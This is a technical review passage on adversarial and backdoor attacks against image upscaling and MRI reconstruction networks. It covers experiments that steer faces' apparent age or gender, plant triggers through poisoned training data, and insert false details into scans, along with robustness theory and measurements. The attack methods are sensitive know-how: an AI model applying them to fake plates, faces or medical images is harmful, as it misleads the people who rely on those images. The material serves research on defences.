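| | Average estimated age | Standard deviation | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 32.7 | 6.6 | 60 |
| GFPGAN, normal | 32.3 | 5.9 | 62 |
| GFPGAN, attacked | 38.8 | 8.9 | 66 |
| RRDB, normal | 30.0 | 4.0 | 48 |
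| RRDB, attacked | 33.9 | 5.4 | 53 |

The attack raised the estimated age of GFPGAN's faces by 6.5 years on average, and the most successful examples had features such as wrinkles. But none of the 1,000 attacked faces reached the target category of over 70, and the highest estimate was 66. The age estimator may be part of the reason, since it gave no one in the original photographs an age above 60.

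Unlike in the gender experiment, the attack shifted RRDB's outputs in the intended direction, by 3.9 years. This was fewer years than GFPGAN's shift, but RRDB's faces also vary less in estimated age. Relative to the normal spread of each network's outputs, the shifts were nearly equal, at 1.1 standard deviations for GFPGAN and 1.0 for RRDB. Ohayon and colleagues conclude that GFPGAN is more vulnerable. Their pictures support this, since RRDB's attacked faces remained blurry and did not look convincingly old, but the difference looks modest from the age estimates alone.

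Some of the contrast between the two experiments may also come from how their results were measured. An attack that makes every face look slightly older raises the average estimated age, but one that makes every face look slightly more female changes the gender count only if some faces cross the classifier's decision boundary.

### Several faces from nearly the same input

To find varied faces, Ohayon and colleagues started from GFPGAN's normal output and added four more pictures, with 150 steps for each. The perturbation limit was 8/255, half that of the gender experiment.

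The published examples differ in hair texture and sometimes in apparent gender, although the loss contained no information about either. These differences came from the upscaler's own sensitivity. This suggests that an attacker could easily make some changes to a face even with a small budget. Ohayon and colleagues showed only a few faces and did not count how often a given feature changed, so the experiment doesn't show how wide a range of changes an attacker could usually choose from.

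The search could also help people who rely on restored images. For example, a radiologist could check whether a suspicious spot appears in every version.

Ohayon and colleagues note that an attacked output may be just as valid a restoration of the input as the original output. For example, a noisy face 32 pixels wide may fit both a man and a woman, in which case the attacker only selects one of several acceptable answers. The attack is still harmful because the victim treats the answer the attacker selected as evidence.

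### One target picture or a whole category

The two experiments test different kinds of control. Choi and colleagues specified the desired number before the attack, so their attacker could have shown a reader a chosen false score. Ohayon and colleagues' attacker could target a woman's face but could not choose which woman. The score card experiment is more relevant to faking a licence plate, where a random wrong digit is of little use. Choosing the exact face matters less to someone who only wants to avoid being recognised, because almost any other face will do.

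The larger sample makes the face experiment better evidence of how often an attack works, but no person judged the 1,000 results, and a classifier can give the attacker's chosen label to a picture whose content has not changed. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* gives an example. The researchers altered the weights of three upscalers, training them to make a classifier label warplanes as tractor trailers. When the classifier had five classes to choose from, it mislabelled 68 to 82 per cent of the warplanes in this way. With the upscaler SwinIR the rate was 80 per cent, and the enlarged pictures were about as faithful as those of an unaltered SwinIR. They still showed aeroplanes, with faint marks along edges and in plain areas.

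An upscaled image that a classifier labels a lorry may still look like an aeroplane. Ohayon and colleagues' second classifier makes this kind of error less likely, since a pattern that fools one classifier may not fool another. The makeup and jewellery in their published examples also show that at least some of the faces really changed. But two classifiers can share a weakness, and nobody knows how many of the 93 changed faces would look like women to a human observer.

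The warplane attack also became less precise as the number of possible labels grew. With 20 classes, only 14 to 26 per cent of the warplanes received the chosen label, while 34 to 60 per cent received some wrong label. Image quality also dropped noticeably. A gender classifier has two labels, so any error produces the one the attacker wanted. A success rate for two categories may therefore be a poor guide to attacks that need one digit out of ten or one person out of thousands.

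No published experiment combines the strengths of the two designs. In such an experiment, researchers would choose a false digit at random for each of a few hundred images of number plates or score cards. They would then ask people to read the attacked and ordinary enlargements without telling them which were which. This requires no new technology, and the attack takes seconds per image.

### A small literature and its newer branches

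The main evidence comes from ESRGAN and 4PP-EUSR, which date from 2018, and GFPGAN, which dates from 2021. Research on realistic upscaling has since moved to diffusion models. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a targeted attack of this kind, successful or failed, on the low-resolution input of a newer upscaler, so it remains unknown whether diffusion upscalers are easier or harder to steer.

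The field was small at first. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, a review of 86 papers, includes three on super-resolution. It probably missed some work, because its search terms included clustering, autoencoders and GANs but not super-resolution. Choi and colleagues' paper is among the three, but the review describes all of them as attempts to damage the output, and its section on super-resolution does not mention the altered score card.

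More recent papers describe the field similarly. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* calls Choi and colleagues' work a preliminary exploration. *RefSR-Adv*, which presents an untargeted attack, divides earlier research into perturbations of the low-resolution input and attacks through training data. Vatolin (2026) uses an adversarial attack to create visible flaws in upscaled images as training examples for programs that detect such flaws. None of these attacks is designed to put chosen content into the picture.

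Attackers who want the upscaler to produce a chosen picture have mostly altered its training data. In a backdoor attack, they add altered examples to a public dataset so that any upscaler trained on it responds to a hidden mark, called the trigger. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this to upscalers that use a second, detailed photograph as a reference. They put a trigger in the reference photographs of 20 per cent of the training examples and replaced the correct outputs with the same picture of letters, buildings and plants.

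MASA-SR, one of Yang and colleagues' two upscalers, reproduced the fixed picture closely. When the trigger was a photographic filter, its outputs on the main test set matched the picture with a PSNR of 30.8 dB, a typical error of about 7 grey levels. The other upscaler, TTSR, matched it poorly, reaching only 13 to 16 dB on the same test set, or typical errors of about 40 to 57 levels. Yang and colleagues still count most of their triggers as successful.

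The MASA-SR result shows that an upscaler can produce a picture completely unrelated to its input, but not that a perturbation alone could achieve this, because training had stored the picture in the network's weights. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) made the altered training examples harder to spot by changing each high-resolution image only slightly, so that it still looked normal to a person but resembled the target in the features that a neural network computes. The resulting upscalers are meant to mislead downstream programs, and their outputs need not look like the target to a person.

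*Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* (2025), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, likewise concerns attacks that need no access to the small images when the upscaler is in use. These attacks are practical where an attacker can't touch the camera feed, but they provide little evidence of how much changing the input can accomplish.

### The nearest recent experiment

The attack most similar to the 2019 one comes from medical imaging. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies instead of pixels, and it usually records only some of them to save time. The network that reconstructs the picture therefore has to fill in what is missing, much as an upscaler does. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*) tried to make the reconstruction show a detail that was not in the patient's body. They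 drew a short white line in the middle of the normal reconstruction and used the edited image as the target.

The attack is a version of I-FGSM with 150 steps and a mask around the line. The loss has one term for the difference from the target inside the mask and another for any change outside it. The tests used knee and brain scans and two networks, U-Net and E2E-VarNet.

The perturbations were small. With a simple formula instead of a network, pictures made from the clean and altered scanner data matched with an average PSNR of at least 50 dB in every test. The networks' reconstructions changed far more, with averages between 26 and 42 dB. But Buğday and colleagues found that inserting the line often distorted the picture far beyond the mask, and in knee scans it tended to change the shape of the joint. They considered these distortions realistic enough to mislead a doctor, but no doctors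 took part in the study.

They do not report how often the line appeared. Their evidence of success is the final loss, which was almost always around 10⁻⁸ or less. This is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the pixel values. The budget was one millionth, which suggests that the pixel values were very small. If they were typically around 0.0001, a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ would mean that the errors were as large as the pixel values themselves.

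The experiment is therefore better evidence that the networks are unstable than that an attacker can control their output. It also shows that penalising changes outside the target area, as a careful attacker of an upscaler would, doesn't guarantee that the rest of the image stays intact. On brain scans, the average normalised error between the clean and attacked reconstructions was 0.76 for U-Net and 0.10 for E2E-VarNet, so the amount of unwanted damage depends heavily on the network.

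## Why upscalers that invent realistic detail can be steered

The attack on 1,000 faces steered GFPGAN, which produces sharp faces, more successfully than it steered RRDB, which produces blurry ones. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, since different scenes can shrink to nearly the same small image. An upscaler that draws each of those scenes sharply must therefore turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output.

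### Two scenes with nearly the same small image

Take two detailed pictures, h₁ and h₂, whose small versions x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, and suppose the upscaler *f* recovers each picture with an error of at most η. Let all distances be typical (root-mean-square) differences per pixel, in grey levels, so that small and large images are comparable. One way to get from h₁ to h₂ is through the two outputs: from h₁ to f(x₁), then to f(x₂), then to h₂. The first and last legs are at most η long, and the detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The two outputs must therefore be at least ‖h₁ − h₂‖ − 2η apart, which sets a minimum for the gain between the two inputs:

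gain ≥ (‖h₁ − h₂‖ − 2η) / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If the small images differ by 2 levels, the detailed ones differ by 40, and the upscaler's error on each is 5, the gain is at least (40 − 2 × 5)/2 = 15. Reducing each error to 1 raises this minimum to 19. If each error is 20, the minimum is zero, because the upscaler can produce the average of the two detailed images for both inputs.

An attacker can use such a pair directly, without computing gradients. Adding x₂ − x₁ to the first small image makes the upscaler, working as intended, draw the second scene with its usual accuracy.

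Gottschling, Antun and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for any reconstruction method in *The troublesome kernel* (2020). The later journal version adds that such instabilities are not rare where they occur, and that standard training may encourage them. This is plausible, since training rewards accuracy on every picture, including both members of such a pair.

It is less clear how often such pairs occur. *Explorable Super Resolution* (Bahat and Michaeli, 2019) presents a tool for browsing realistic enlargements that all shrink to exactly the same small image but can differ in meaning as well as texture. Near-matches are harder to find among whole pictures in a fixed collection. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain scans for two whose incomplete scanner data differed by no more than noise, and found none. They had more success with 179 satellite images after cutting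 them into about 100,000 patches, each 16 pixels wide and shrunk to 4. This suggests that two readings of the same input are most likely to be found in small details, and an attacker can change a digit by altering only a small detail.

### From accuracy to realism

The two-image bound doesn't explain why GFPGAN was easier to steer than RRDB. GAN-trained upscalers usually have larger pixel errors than networks trained on pixel error, so the bound demands less gain from them. Ohayon and colleagues proved a different theorem, in which realism and consistency take the place of accuracy. It covers every deterministic upscaler, provided that shrinking loses some information:

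Lip(f) ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant, here the largest gain between any two small images that could really occur. W is the Wasserstein distance between two collections of pairs, one of real photographs with their own small versions and the other of upscaled pictures with the small images they came from. This distance is the least average amount by which the pairs in one collection would have to change to turn it into the other. W is zero only if the upscaler is both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent.

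An upscaler that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would produce perfectly realistic images, but its input-output pairs would look nothing like real pairs of low- and high-resolution images.

The positive constants m₁ and m₂ depend on the photographs, the way of shrinking them and the way of measuring distance. Once an upper limit on W is set, the same constants hold for every upscaler whose W is below it. As W approaches zero, the required Lipschitz constant grows without limit. If W is large, the right-hand side can be negative, and the theorem then places no constraint on the Lipschitz constant.

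Suppose a pixel of a certain shade in the small image comes from a black detail half the time and from a white one the other half. To look realistic, the upscaler's outputs for that shade must also be black about half the time. An upscaler that samples can choose at random, but a deterministic one can only base the choice on tiny, meaningless differences between inputs. One shade then gives black, a barely lighter one gives white, and the next gives black again. The finer this alternation, the more closely the upscaler's pairs of inputs and outputs resemble real ones, and the less an attacker has to change the input to switch the output.

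### How the proof works

The proof turns this intuition into four steps:

1. Because shrinking loses information, some share *q* of small images fit two clearly different groups of detailed pictures. Each group has a probability of at least *k*, and every picture in one group is at least a distance β from every picture in the other.
2. If W is small, one can match each real pair with one of the upscaler's pairs so that the average distance between matched pairs is W. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average, then guarantees that most matched pairs are close together.
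3. Some small image must therefore have close matches from both groups. In other words, there are two inputs near it that the upscaler turns into clearly different pictures, one close to each group.
4. The two-image argument gives the gain between those two inputs.

In the second step, Ohayon and colleagues count a match as close if its distance is below a multiple of √W. A multiple of W itself also works, and it leads to a stronger bound with constants that are easier to interpret:

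Lip(f) ≥ βkq/(4W) − 1

In a case that favours the attacker, every small image has two equally likely explanations, 40 grey levels apart. Then β is 40, *k* is 1/2 and *q* is 1, so the bound is 5/W − 1. Erasing a dark stroke took a gain of about 10 in the earlier example. For the bound to guarantee a gain that large, W would have to be below half a grey level, so the upscaler's texture would have to match real texture almost perfectly. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why realism and sensitivity go together than at explaining how large the gains in actual attacks are.

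### A single number in place of a picture

Ohayon and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple restoration task. The signal is one random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Adding independent noise with the same standard deviation gives a reading *r*, and a small network estimates the signal from *r* alone.

The estimate that minimises squared error is *r*/2, a straight line with a gentle slope. Ohayon and colleagues instead trained the network as part of a GAN, in which a second network received each signal or estimate together with its reading. The estimates then zigzagged steeply as *r* increased, so neighbouring readings produced very different estimates. When the researchers added a penalty for such differences, the line became smoother, but the pairs of estimates and readings became less realistic. A heavier penalty strengthened both effects.

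In the same example, dividing the reading by √2 is an important exception because it is both realistic and stable. The estimates follow exactly the same bell curve as the true signals, and the slope is only about 0.71. The rule is also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.59, against 1.0 for a random draw from the signals that fit the reading. However, it is weak on consistency. Subtracting the estimate from the reading should leave noise that is unrelated to the estimate and has a standard deviation of 1, but it leaves a fixed multiple of the estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

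Realism alone therefore doesn't make a restoration method sensitive, and a designer might gain stability by giving up some consistency. It is still unknown whether a comparably stable and realistic rule exists for photographs.

### Measurements with changes of one grey level

Ohayon and colleagues tested whether real networks follow the theorem by measuring 14 fourfold upscalers on 100 photographs from DIV2K, a standard test collection. They prepared the small images either by bicubic shrinking or by one of two procedures from competitions on real-world super-resolution.

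They ran an untargeted I-FGSM attack on each network with a budget of 1/255, so no input value moved by more than one grey level. They kept the budget this small so that the altered images would remain realistic, since the theorem covers only small images that could really occur. They then divided the change in each output by the change in its input and averaged the result over the photographs. This average is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

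To approximate W, they cut the images into 46,500 pairs of matching small and large patches, used an image-recognition network to describe each patch by 2,048 numbers, and compared the statistics of real and upscaled pairs. By this measure, networks that produced more realistic pairs tended to be more sensitive, for all three ways of making the small images.

The trend is probably real, but the main plots make it look tidier than it is by leaving out the networks far from it, which appear in an appendix. Those networks need not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum sensitivity, so an unrealistic upscaler can also be sensitive. The networks in the comparison differ in architecture and training data as well as in realism. Ohayon and colleagues found the same relation with three other measures of how realistic the pairs were, but one of those measures ignores consistency.

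A large average in the measurements means that the network is sensitive near many ordinary photographs. The theorem doesn't show this, because a large Lipschitz constant could come from a single pair of inputs.

### A large change is not a chosen change

Neither the theorem nor these measurements show that an attacker can choose the picture. The proof comes closer, because it finds two inputs near the same small image that lead to two different realistic pictures. Ohayon and colleagues argue informally that if W is small, the inputs in a small ball around a given image should produce roughly the whole range of detailed pictures that fit it. An attacker could then pick any of them. This is the best theoretical reason to expect targeted attacks to work, and it fits the series of different faces that the same researchers obtained from GFPGAN.

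This is still an intuition, and weakest for unlikely targets. W is an average, so leaving out rare pictures barely changes it. If the attacker's target makes up one in a hundred of the realistic pictures that fit the input, *k* falls from 1/2 to 1/100 and the first term of the bound becomes fifty times smaller. The ball might also be larger than the attacker's budget. Even if a suitable input exists within the budget, the gradient may not lead to it, because on a steep zigzag a search that takes small steps can stop at the nearest peak, far from the picture the attacker wants.

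### Which targets a consistent upscaler can produce

Consistency puts a firm limit on the attacker. Write D for the shrinking step and *x* for the original small image. A perfectly consistent upscaler satisfies D(f(x)) = x for every input, and altered inputs are no exception:

D(f(x + δ)) = x + δ

δ changes each pixel by at most the budget α, so the shrunken output lies within α of the original input *x* at every pixel. The attacker therefore cannot reach a target *t* if D(t) differs from *x* by more than α at even one pixel. Real upscalers are only roughly consistent. If shrinking their output reproduces the input they were given to within τ, the limit rises to α + τ. For example, a budget of 16 levels and an inconsistency of 3 allow a difference of 19.

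Iagaru and colleagues proved a similar limit for ordinary noise. If noise moves the small image by less than ε, and the upscaled picture is consistent to within ε, any details the upscaler invents can change the small image by at most 2ε.

Consistency limits only what survives shrinking. Even with a budget of zero, it allows any rearrangement of pixels that leaves the small image unchanged, but it does not allow the removal of a broad, dark stroke.

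To turn the 7 on the score card into a 9, ESRGAN had to close a loop at the upper left. If the added strokes would still be broad and dark after the output is shrunk to the input's size, a consistent upscaler could not have drawn them. Shrinking ESRGAN's output and comparing it with the input would then reveal the mismatch.

The size of a detail is a poor guide to whether it shows up in incomplete data. Iagaru and colleagues edited detailed brain images while keeping the incomplete scanner data almost unchanged. They could add or remove blood vessels and add a cyst, and the results looked realistic. When they tried to add a tissue mass from another scan, too much of it showed up in the data, and what remained after they removed that part looked quite different from the original mass.

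These scans also show that a target may not appear in the output even when it fits the input data. Iagaru and colleagues computed the scanner data for each edited image and gave it to a U-Net, a common reconstruction network. The added cyst did not appear in the network's output. The equivalent experiment for an upscaler is the simplest attack, which shrinks the target and uses the result as the input. This attack fails when the shrunken image matches several possible larger images and the network produces one other than the target. A gradient search would then have to find a different input that produces the target.

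Bahat and Michaeli also designed a wrapper for existing upscalers that guarantees their outputs shrink exactly to the input. With it, the limit would hold with τ = 0. But the wrapper doesn't restrict details that vanish in shrinking, so a small change to the input could still switch the output between two pictures that have nearly the same small version. By Ohayon and colleagues' theorem, increasing consistency without losing realism should raise the minimum sensitivity, because it brings the input-output pairs closer to real ones. Consistency therefore rules out many targets but may make the remaining ones easier to reach.

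### Whether a plausible altered picture is wrong

An attacked picture can do harm even if it looks natural and fits the original small image. It is also wrong, judged against the scene, if it shows something that wasn't there. Iagaru and colleagues define hallucination in roughly this way, and their definition doesn't require an attacker. They also prove that if a small image fits more than one realistic picture, any realistic and consistent upscaler that always gives nearly the same output will invent a detail for some scene. Ordinary output can therefore be wrong too, so it can't serve as the standard for judging whether an attacked picture is correct.

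Whether the attack makes errors more frequent depends on what the attacker knows. If each small face fits a man and a woman equally well, the upscaler's ordinary output has the wrong gender half the time. If an attacker turns every face into a woman's, the output is still wrong half the time in a population with equal numbers of men and women, but every error now shows a man as a woman. An attacker who took the original photographs knows each person's gender and can choose the wrong one every time, which raises the error rate to 100 per cent.

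Many ambiguous inputs also have one reading that is more likely than the others. Suppose a blurred number has a 95 per cent chance of being 87 and a 5 per cent chance of being 89. Both readings fit the input, but an upscaler that draws 87 is usually right, and an attacker who forces it to draw 89 usually makes it wrong. An altered picture can therefore be plausible but probably wrong, so plausibility is a weak defence of it.

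Whether an output fits the original input also depends on how noisy that input is. A consistent upscaler's output, once downscaled, matches the altered image exactly but may differ from the original by the full budget. A difference of 16 levels is too large to be noise in a clean photograph, where the noise is one or two levels, but at a single pixel it could be noise in the gender experiment's noisy faces.

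Some uses tolerate more invention than others. Iagaru and colleagues point out that a feature may be unacceptable for measurement but still useful for diagnosis. Changing the hair texture in a family portrait does little harm, but changing any character on a number plate is an error.

### Upscalers that sample at random

The perception-robustness theorem does not cover upscalers that sample at random. A perfect sampler would draw each realistic picture that fits the input as often as it really occurs, so it could combine perfect realism with perfect consistency without the zigzag. In *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022), Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues proved that only such a sampler can do both. They also found that random sampling greatly reduces the conflict between realism and robustness.

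An input might fit an 87 with 51 per cent probability and an 89 with 49 per cent, and a slight change to it might reverse those odds. A program that always draws the likelier number would then switch from 87 to 89, while a perfect sampler would draw 89 in 51 per cent of runs instead of 49. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how the probabilities of the possible solutions can change smoothly even where the single best solution jumps. Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, proved that suitably trained generators of this kind give robust results for individual inputs.

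Such results describe the whole range of possible outputs, but a victim usually sees only one. A program that fixes its random numbers to make its output repeatable is deterministic, so the theorem applies to it again. Random input can also have little effect on the output. Ohayon and colleagues point out that GAN-trained networks often learn to ignore it, and that many developers leave it out for that reason.

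Sampling also gives an attacker who controls the upscaling program an easier option, which is to run it repeatedly on the unaltered image and keep the picture they want. If 89 appears in 5 per cent of runs, this takes 20 attempts on average, and the small image shows no trace of tampering.

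## How strongly different upscalers react to small input changes

Most experiments on attacked upscalers are untargeted. They show how far a perturbation can move the output, but not how well an attacker can steer it. The difference is easiest to see for very small perturbations, to which an upscaler responds almost linearly:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

J is a table of the effect of each input value on each output value. An untargeted attack only needs Jδ to be large, while a targeted attack needs Jδ to match the difference between the target and the normal output.

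Suppose a network amplifies the difference between two neighbouring pixels 16 times but leaves changes in their average at their original size. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 2 levels can raise one and lower the other, which produces stripes 32 levels above and below the average. Lowering both pixels darkens the output by only 2 levels. An untargeted attack would exploit the gain of 16, but an attacker who wants a broad dark stroke is limited to the gain of 1.

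### The networks of 2017 and 2018

Choi and colleagues attacked eight fourfold upscalers, all a year or two old in 2019, with budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. EDSR's gain of about 16 was measured in one of these tests, on the five photographs of Set5 with a budget of 8/255. The next table shows results for the same budget on the 100 photographs of BSD100. The PSNR compares each network's attacked output with its normal output, and the last column converts it into a typical change per pixel.

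| Upscaler | Parameters (millions) | Layers | GAN training | PSNR (dB) | Change (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 351 | yes | 9.57 | 85 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 351 | no | 14.59 | 48 |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 95 | yes | 15.02 | 45 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 815 | no | 15.89 | 41 |
| EDSR | 43.1 | 69 | no | 16.14 | 40 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 37 | no | 19.19 | 28 |
| CARN | 1.1 | 34 | no | 19.40 | 27 |
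| CARN-M | 0.3 | 43 | no | 26.66 | 12 |

Two images of random static differ by about 104 levels, so a change of 85 levels ruins the picture. Bicubic interpolation was far more robust than the networks as a group. With the usual bicubic weights, an attack within this budget can't change any output pixel by more than 12.5 levels.

ESRGAN and RRDB differ only in training, so the gap between them shows the effect of GAN training, which nearly doubled the change in the output. The face experiment with GFPGAN and RRDB couldn't isolate this effect, although the comparison here measures only how much an attack damages the output, not whether it can produce a chosen image. GAN training alone doesn't determine the ranking. Choi and colleagues describe both GAN-trained networks, ESRGAN and 4PP-EUSR, as the most vulnerable, but on these photographs RRDB's output changed slightly more than 4PP-EUSR's.

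Larger networks also tended to react more strongly. EDSR has almost thirty times as many parameters as EDSR-baseline, its smaller version, and its output changed by 40 levels instead of 28. But the relation is loose, since RRDB's output changed more than EDSR's with fewer than half the parameters. The number of layers is also an unreliable guide, since CARN-M has more layers than CARN but was much harder to damage.

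Choi and colleagues also estimated each network's sensitivity without running an attack. They made 1,024 random perturbations of at most one grey level, computed the gradient of the untargeted loss at each, summed its absolute values, and took the largest sum as a sensitivity index. This is a sensible estimate because the best small attack step changes the loss by the budget times such a sum. The index closely tracked the damage from real attacks across networks and across photographs fed to the same network. An attacker who can choose among many video frames could therefore use it to find the one that is easiest to disturb. The same calculation with a targeted loss would measure how quickly the output starts to move toward a chosen picture, but not how close it would get.

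### Fine patterns and broad strokes

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Image Destruction*, compared 16 networks that turn one image into another. Five were upscalers, and the rest removed noise or blur, coloured black-and-white photographs, or translated between kinds of picture, such as horses and zebras. To compare them, the researchers defined a vulnerability index:

VI = PSNR of the attacked input / PSNR of the attacked output

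An index of 1 means the input and output are degraded about equally, and EDSR scores 41.37 / 17.05 ≈ 2.4 on Set5. The index is convenient for ranking networks but hard to interpret, because it divides one logarithm by another. Input and output PSNRs of 40 and 20 dB give an index of 2, as do 30 and 15 dB, but the gain is 10 in the first case and 5.6 in the second. Subtracting the two PSNR values would have preserved the gain.

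Random noise produced an index near 1 for every network, so upscalers don't amplify every disturbance. The attack raised the index well above 1 for all the networks except the denoisers. Choi and colleagues explain that a denoiser learns to remove whatever doesn't belong to the picture, including the perturbation, while an upscaler learns to find and strengthen faint traces of detail, so it strengthens the perturbation too. As with ESRGAN and RRDB, the GAN-trained SRGAN produced more damaged pictures than SRResNet, which has the same architecture.

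The most useful experiment for judging targeted attacks restricted the perturbation to either fine or broad patterns. A discrete cosine transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to pixel-by-pixel alternation. At each step of the attack, the researchers kept only the broadest quarter of the waves in each direction, or only the finest quarter. Upscalers were more vulnerable to the fine patterns. Broad patterns passed into the output without much change, so an attack using them could seriously damage the output only by visibly damaging the input too.

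This matches the two-pixel example and suggests why erasing a broad stroke should be hard. Untargeted attacks find high gains mostly in fine texture, while a stroke several LR pixels wide consists largely of low spatial frequencies. A thin line or the edge of an eyelid should be easier to alter. The score card example is consistent with this, since the strokes of a small printed digit may be only a pixel or two wide in the LR image.

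Unlike the upscalers, the one deblurring network in the comparison was more vulnerable to broad patterns. This is another reason to be careful about generalizing to upscalers from the deblurring attack that turned a woman's face into a baby's. Changing the shape of a face requires broad changes, which a deblurring network may amplify where an upscaler does not.

The damage to upscalers also looked more like noise than new content. When the researchers replaced PSNR with SSIM, which compares local structure, upscalers did worse relative to the translation networks. They attribute this to attacked translation networks tending to alter textures in ways that bothered viewers less than the upscalers' noise-like distortion. PSNR can therefore drop sharply even when the picture's original content remains under the noise.

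### Choosing where the damage appears

In Choi and colleagues' partial attack, which perturbed only the central quarter of the LR image, the networks ranked in the same order as in the full attack. The PSNR of ESRGAN's output outside that area fell below 30 dB in every test except Set5 with a budget of 1/255. On the other two test sets, changes of at most one grey level in the centre moved the surroundings by more than 8 levels. This spread makes it harder for an attacker to control where a change appears, which is a step toward controlling its content.

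Malyshev, Molodetskikh and Vatolin (2026), in *Using Adversarial Attacks for Localized Generation of Super-Resolution Artifacts*, wanted their training examples for flaw detectors to resemble natural flaws, which usually stay within one object or area. They attacked DRCT, a transformer upscaler from 2024. A transformer lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly, whereas a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring pixels. A segmentation program outlined a large object or area in each of 2,101 photographs, and the attack maximised the error inside the outline while minimising it outside:

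L = error inside the outline − error outside the outline

The second term kept visible damage from spreading to the rest of the picture. Some pixels outside the outlines still changed, but their texture stayed intact. Five steps of one grey level each were enough. Malyshev and colleagues ran existing flaw detectors on the results and compared the detected areas with the outlines. The best overlap was about 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, so the damage mostly appeared where they wanted it.

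This attack has the most precise control in the untargeted literature. It can make a recent transformer fail in one area of the image and work normally elsewhere, but it doesn't control what appears in the damaged area. Replacing the first term of its loss with the distance to a chosen picture would make the attack targeted. That is a much stricter goal, because any ugly texture satisfies the existing loss.

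### Reusing a perturbation

With a perturbation that works on many images, an attacker would not need to see each one in advance. Choi and colleagues looked for such a universal perturbation by cropping all the images in a set to the same size and maximising the average damage. The universal perturbation changed the input slightly more than one made for a single image and did slightly less damage. One computed for RCAN on BSD100 with a budget of 4/255 also left clear artefacts on photographs from another set.

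Universal perturbations suit an attacker who wants to spoil everything a camera records. Using them to produce chosen content looks much harder, because the same pattern would have to turn a 7 into a 9 wherever the 7 appears, unless the digit is always in the same place, as in a time stamp.

An attacker without access to the victim's network needs a perturbation made on another network to transfer. Choi and colleagues tested each of their eight networks on the adversarial images made for the other seven, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The results depended heavily on the receiving network. ESRGAN fell to between 15 and 19 dB whatever the source, and images made for the small EDSR-baseline changed its output by about 45 levels, more than a direct attack on EDSR changed EDSR's output. CARN-M stayed between 33 and 40 dB, a change of roughly 2 to 5 levels.

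A shared architecture gave the attacker little help. Perturbations made for ESRGAN, which has the same architecture as RRDB, reduced RRDB to 24.5 dB, but those made for the differently built EDSR-baseline and CARN reduced it to about 22 dB. Perturbations made for these two small networks transferred best overall, and those made for RCAN transferred worst. Choi and colleagues suggest that RCAN recovers texture in a way that other networks don't.

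These figures probably overstate how well a targeted attack would transfer. An untargeted perturbation transfers if it changes the second network's output strongly in any way, while a targeted one has to make that network produce the same false image. Perturbations made on ESRGAN, the network used for the score card, also transferred fairly poorly. Choi and colleagues do not report feeding the altered score card to their other networks, which would have been a quick way to test whether another upscaler also produces an 89.

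The 2021 comparison found that universal perturbations can transfer between tasks. Perturbations made for image-translation networks degraded SRGAN's output as much as those made for other upscalers. Choi and colleagues suspect that SRGAN is especially vulnerable because GAN training teaches it to produce complex texture. Since the translation networks perform an entirely different task, SRGAN's sensitivity to many fine patterns explains the transfer better than the two networks having learned the same response.

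### Upscalers that accept any scale factor

LIIF and its successors store an image as a continuous function. One part of the network extracts features from the LR input, and a second part returns the colour at any coordinate, so the same network can enlarge an image by 2, 3.7 or 30. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* presents an untargeted attack on such networks, called SIAGT. It divides the image into as many blocks as there are LR pixels and picks four random points *p* in each. With *f*(*x*, *p*) for the colours at those points, the loss is

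L = ‖f(x + δ, p) − f(x, p)‖ + 2 · ‖f(x + δ, p + s) − f(x + δ, p)‖

where *s* is a tiny random shift. The first term moves the colours away from their normal values. The second drives neighbouring points apart, which adds fine texture that upscalers handle badly.

SIAGT, which measures the output at only a few points, is almost as strong as the 2019 attack, which uses every output pixel. On BSD100 at fourfold enlargement, SIAGT reduced LIIF's output to 16.62 dB, and the 2019 attack reduced it to 16.37 dB. The damage barely depended on the scale factor, with 17.85 dB at twofold and 17.75 dB at thirtyfold enlargement. Even when the image was enlarged by only one per cent, the result was 27.10 dB, which means that an input change of 3 levels typically changed the output by 11. Much of the sensitivity therefore comes from the network's attempt to reconstruct detail rather than the number of pixels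 it adds.

The paper's test of different budgets, at fourfold enlargement, shows where the gain stops growing. The budgets below are in true grey levels, which are half the paper's nominal figures because LIIF's pixel range is twice as wide as usual.

| Budget (levels) | Typical input change | Typical output change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 25 | 15 |
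| 4 | 3.1 | 38 | 12 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 47 | 8 |

Doubling the budget from 4 to 8 levels increases the damage by only a quarter, probably because many output pixels have by then moved about as far as the range from black to white allows. The linear approximation fails well before this point, so multiplying a gain measured at one level cannot predict the effect of a 16-level targeted attack. The half-level result is also impractical, because saving the image in an ordinary file would round away most of the perturbation.

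A third network, CiaoSR, reacted more strongly than LIIF in the fairer comparison, which uses LIIF's result with 8 true levels. CiaoSR's output moved by about 61 levels, compared with 47 for LIIF. The main results, where CiaoSR scores 12.35 dB at fourfold enlargement, make it look much weaker than LIIF partly because its input had changed almost twice as much. This is probably because CiaoSR's code stores pixels from 0 to 1, so the same nominal budget allows twice the change.

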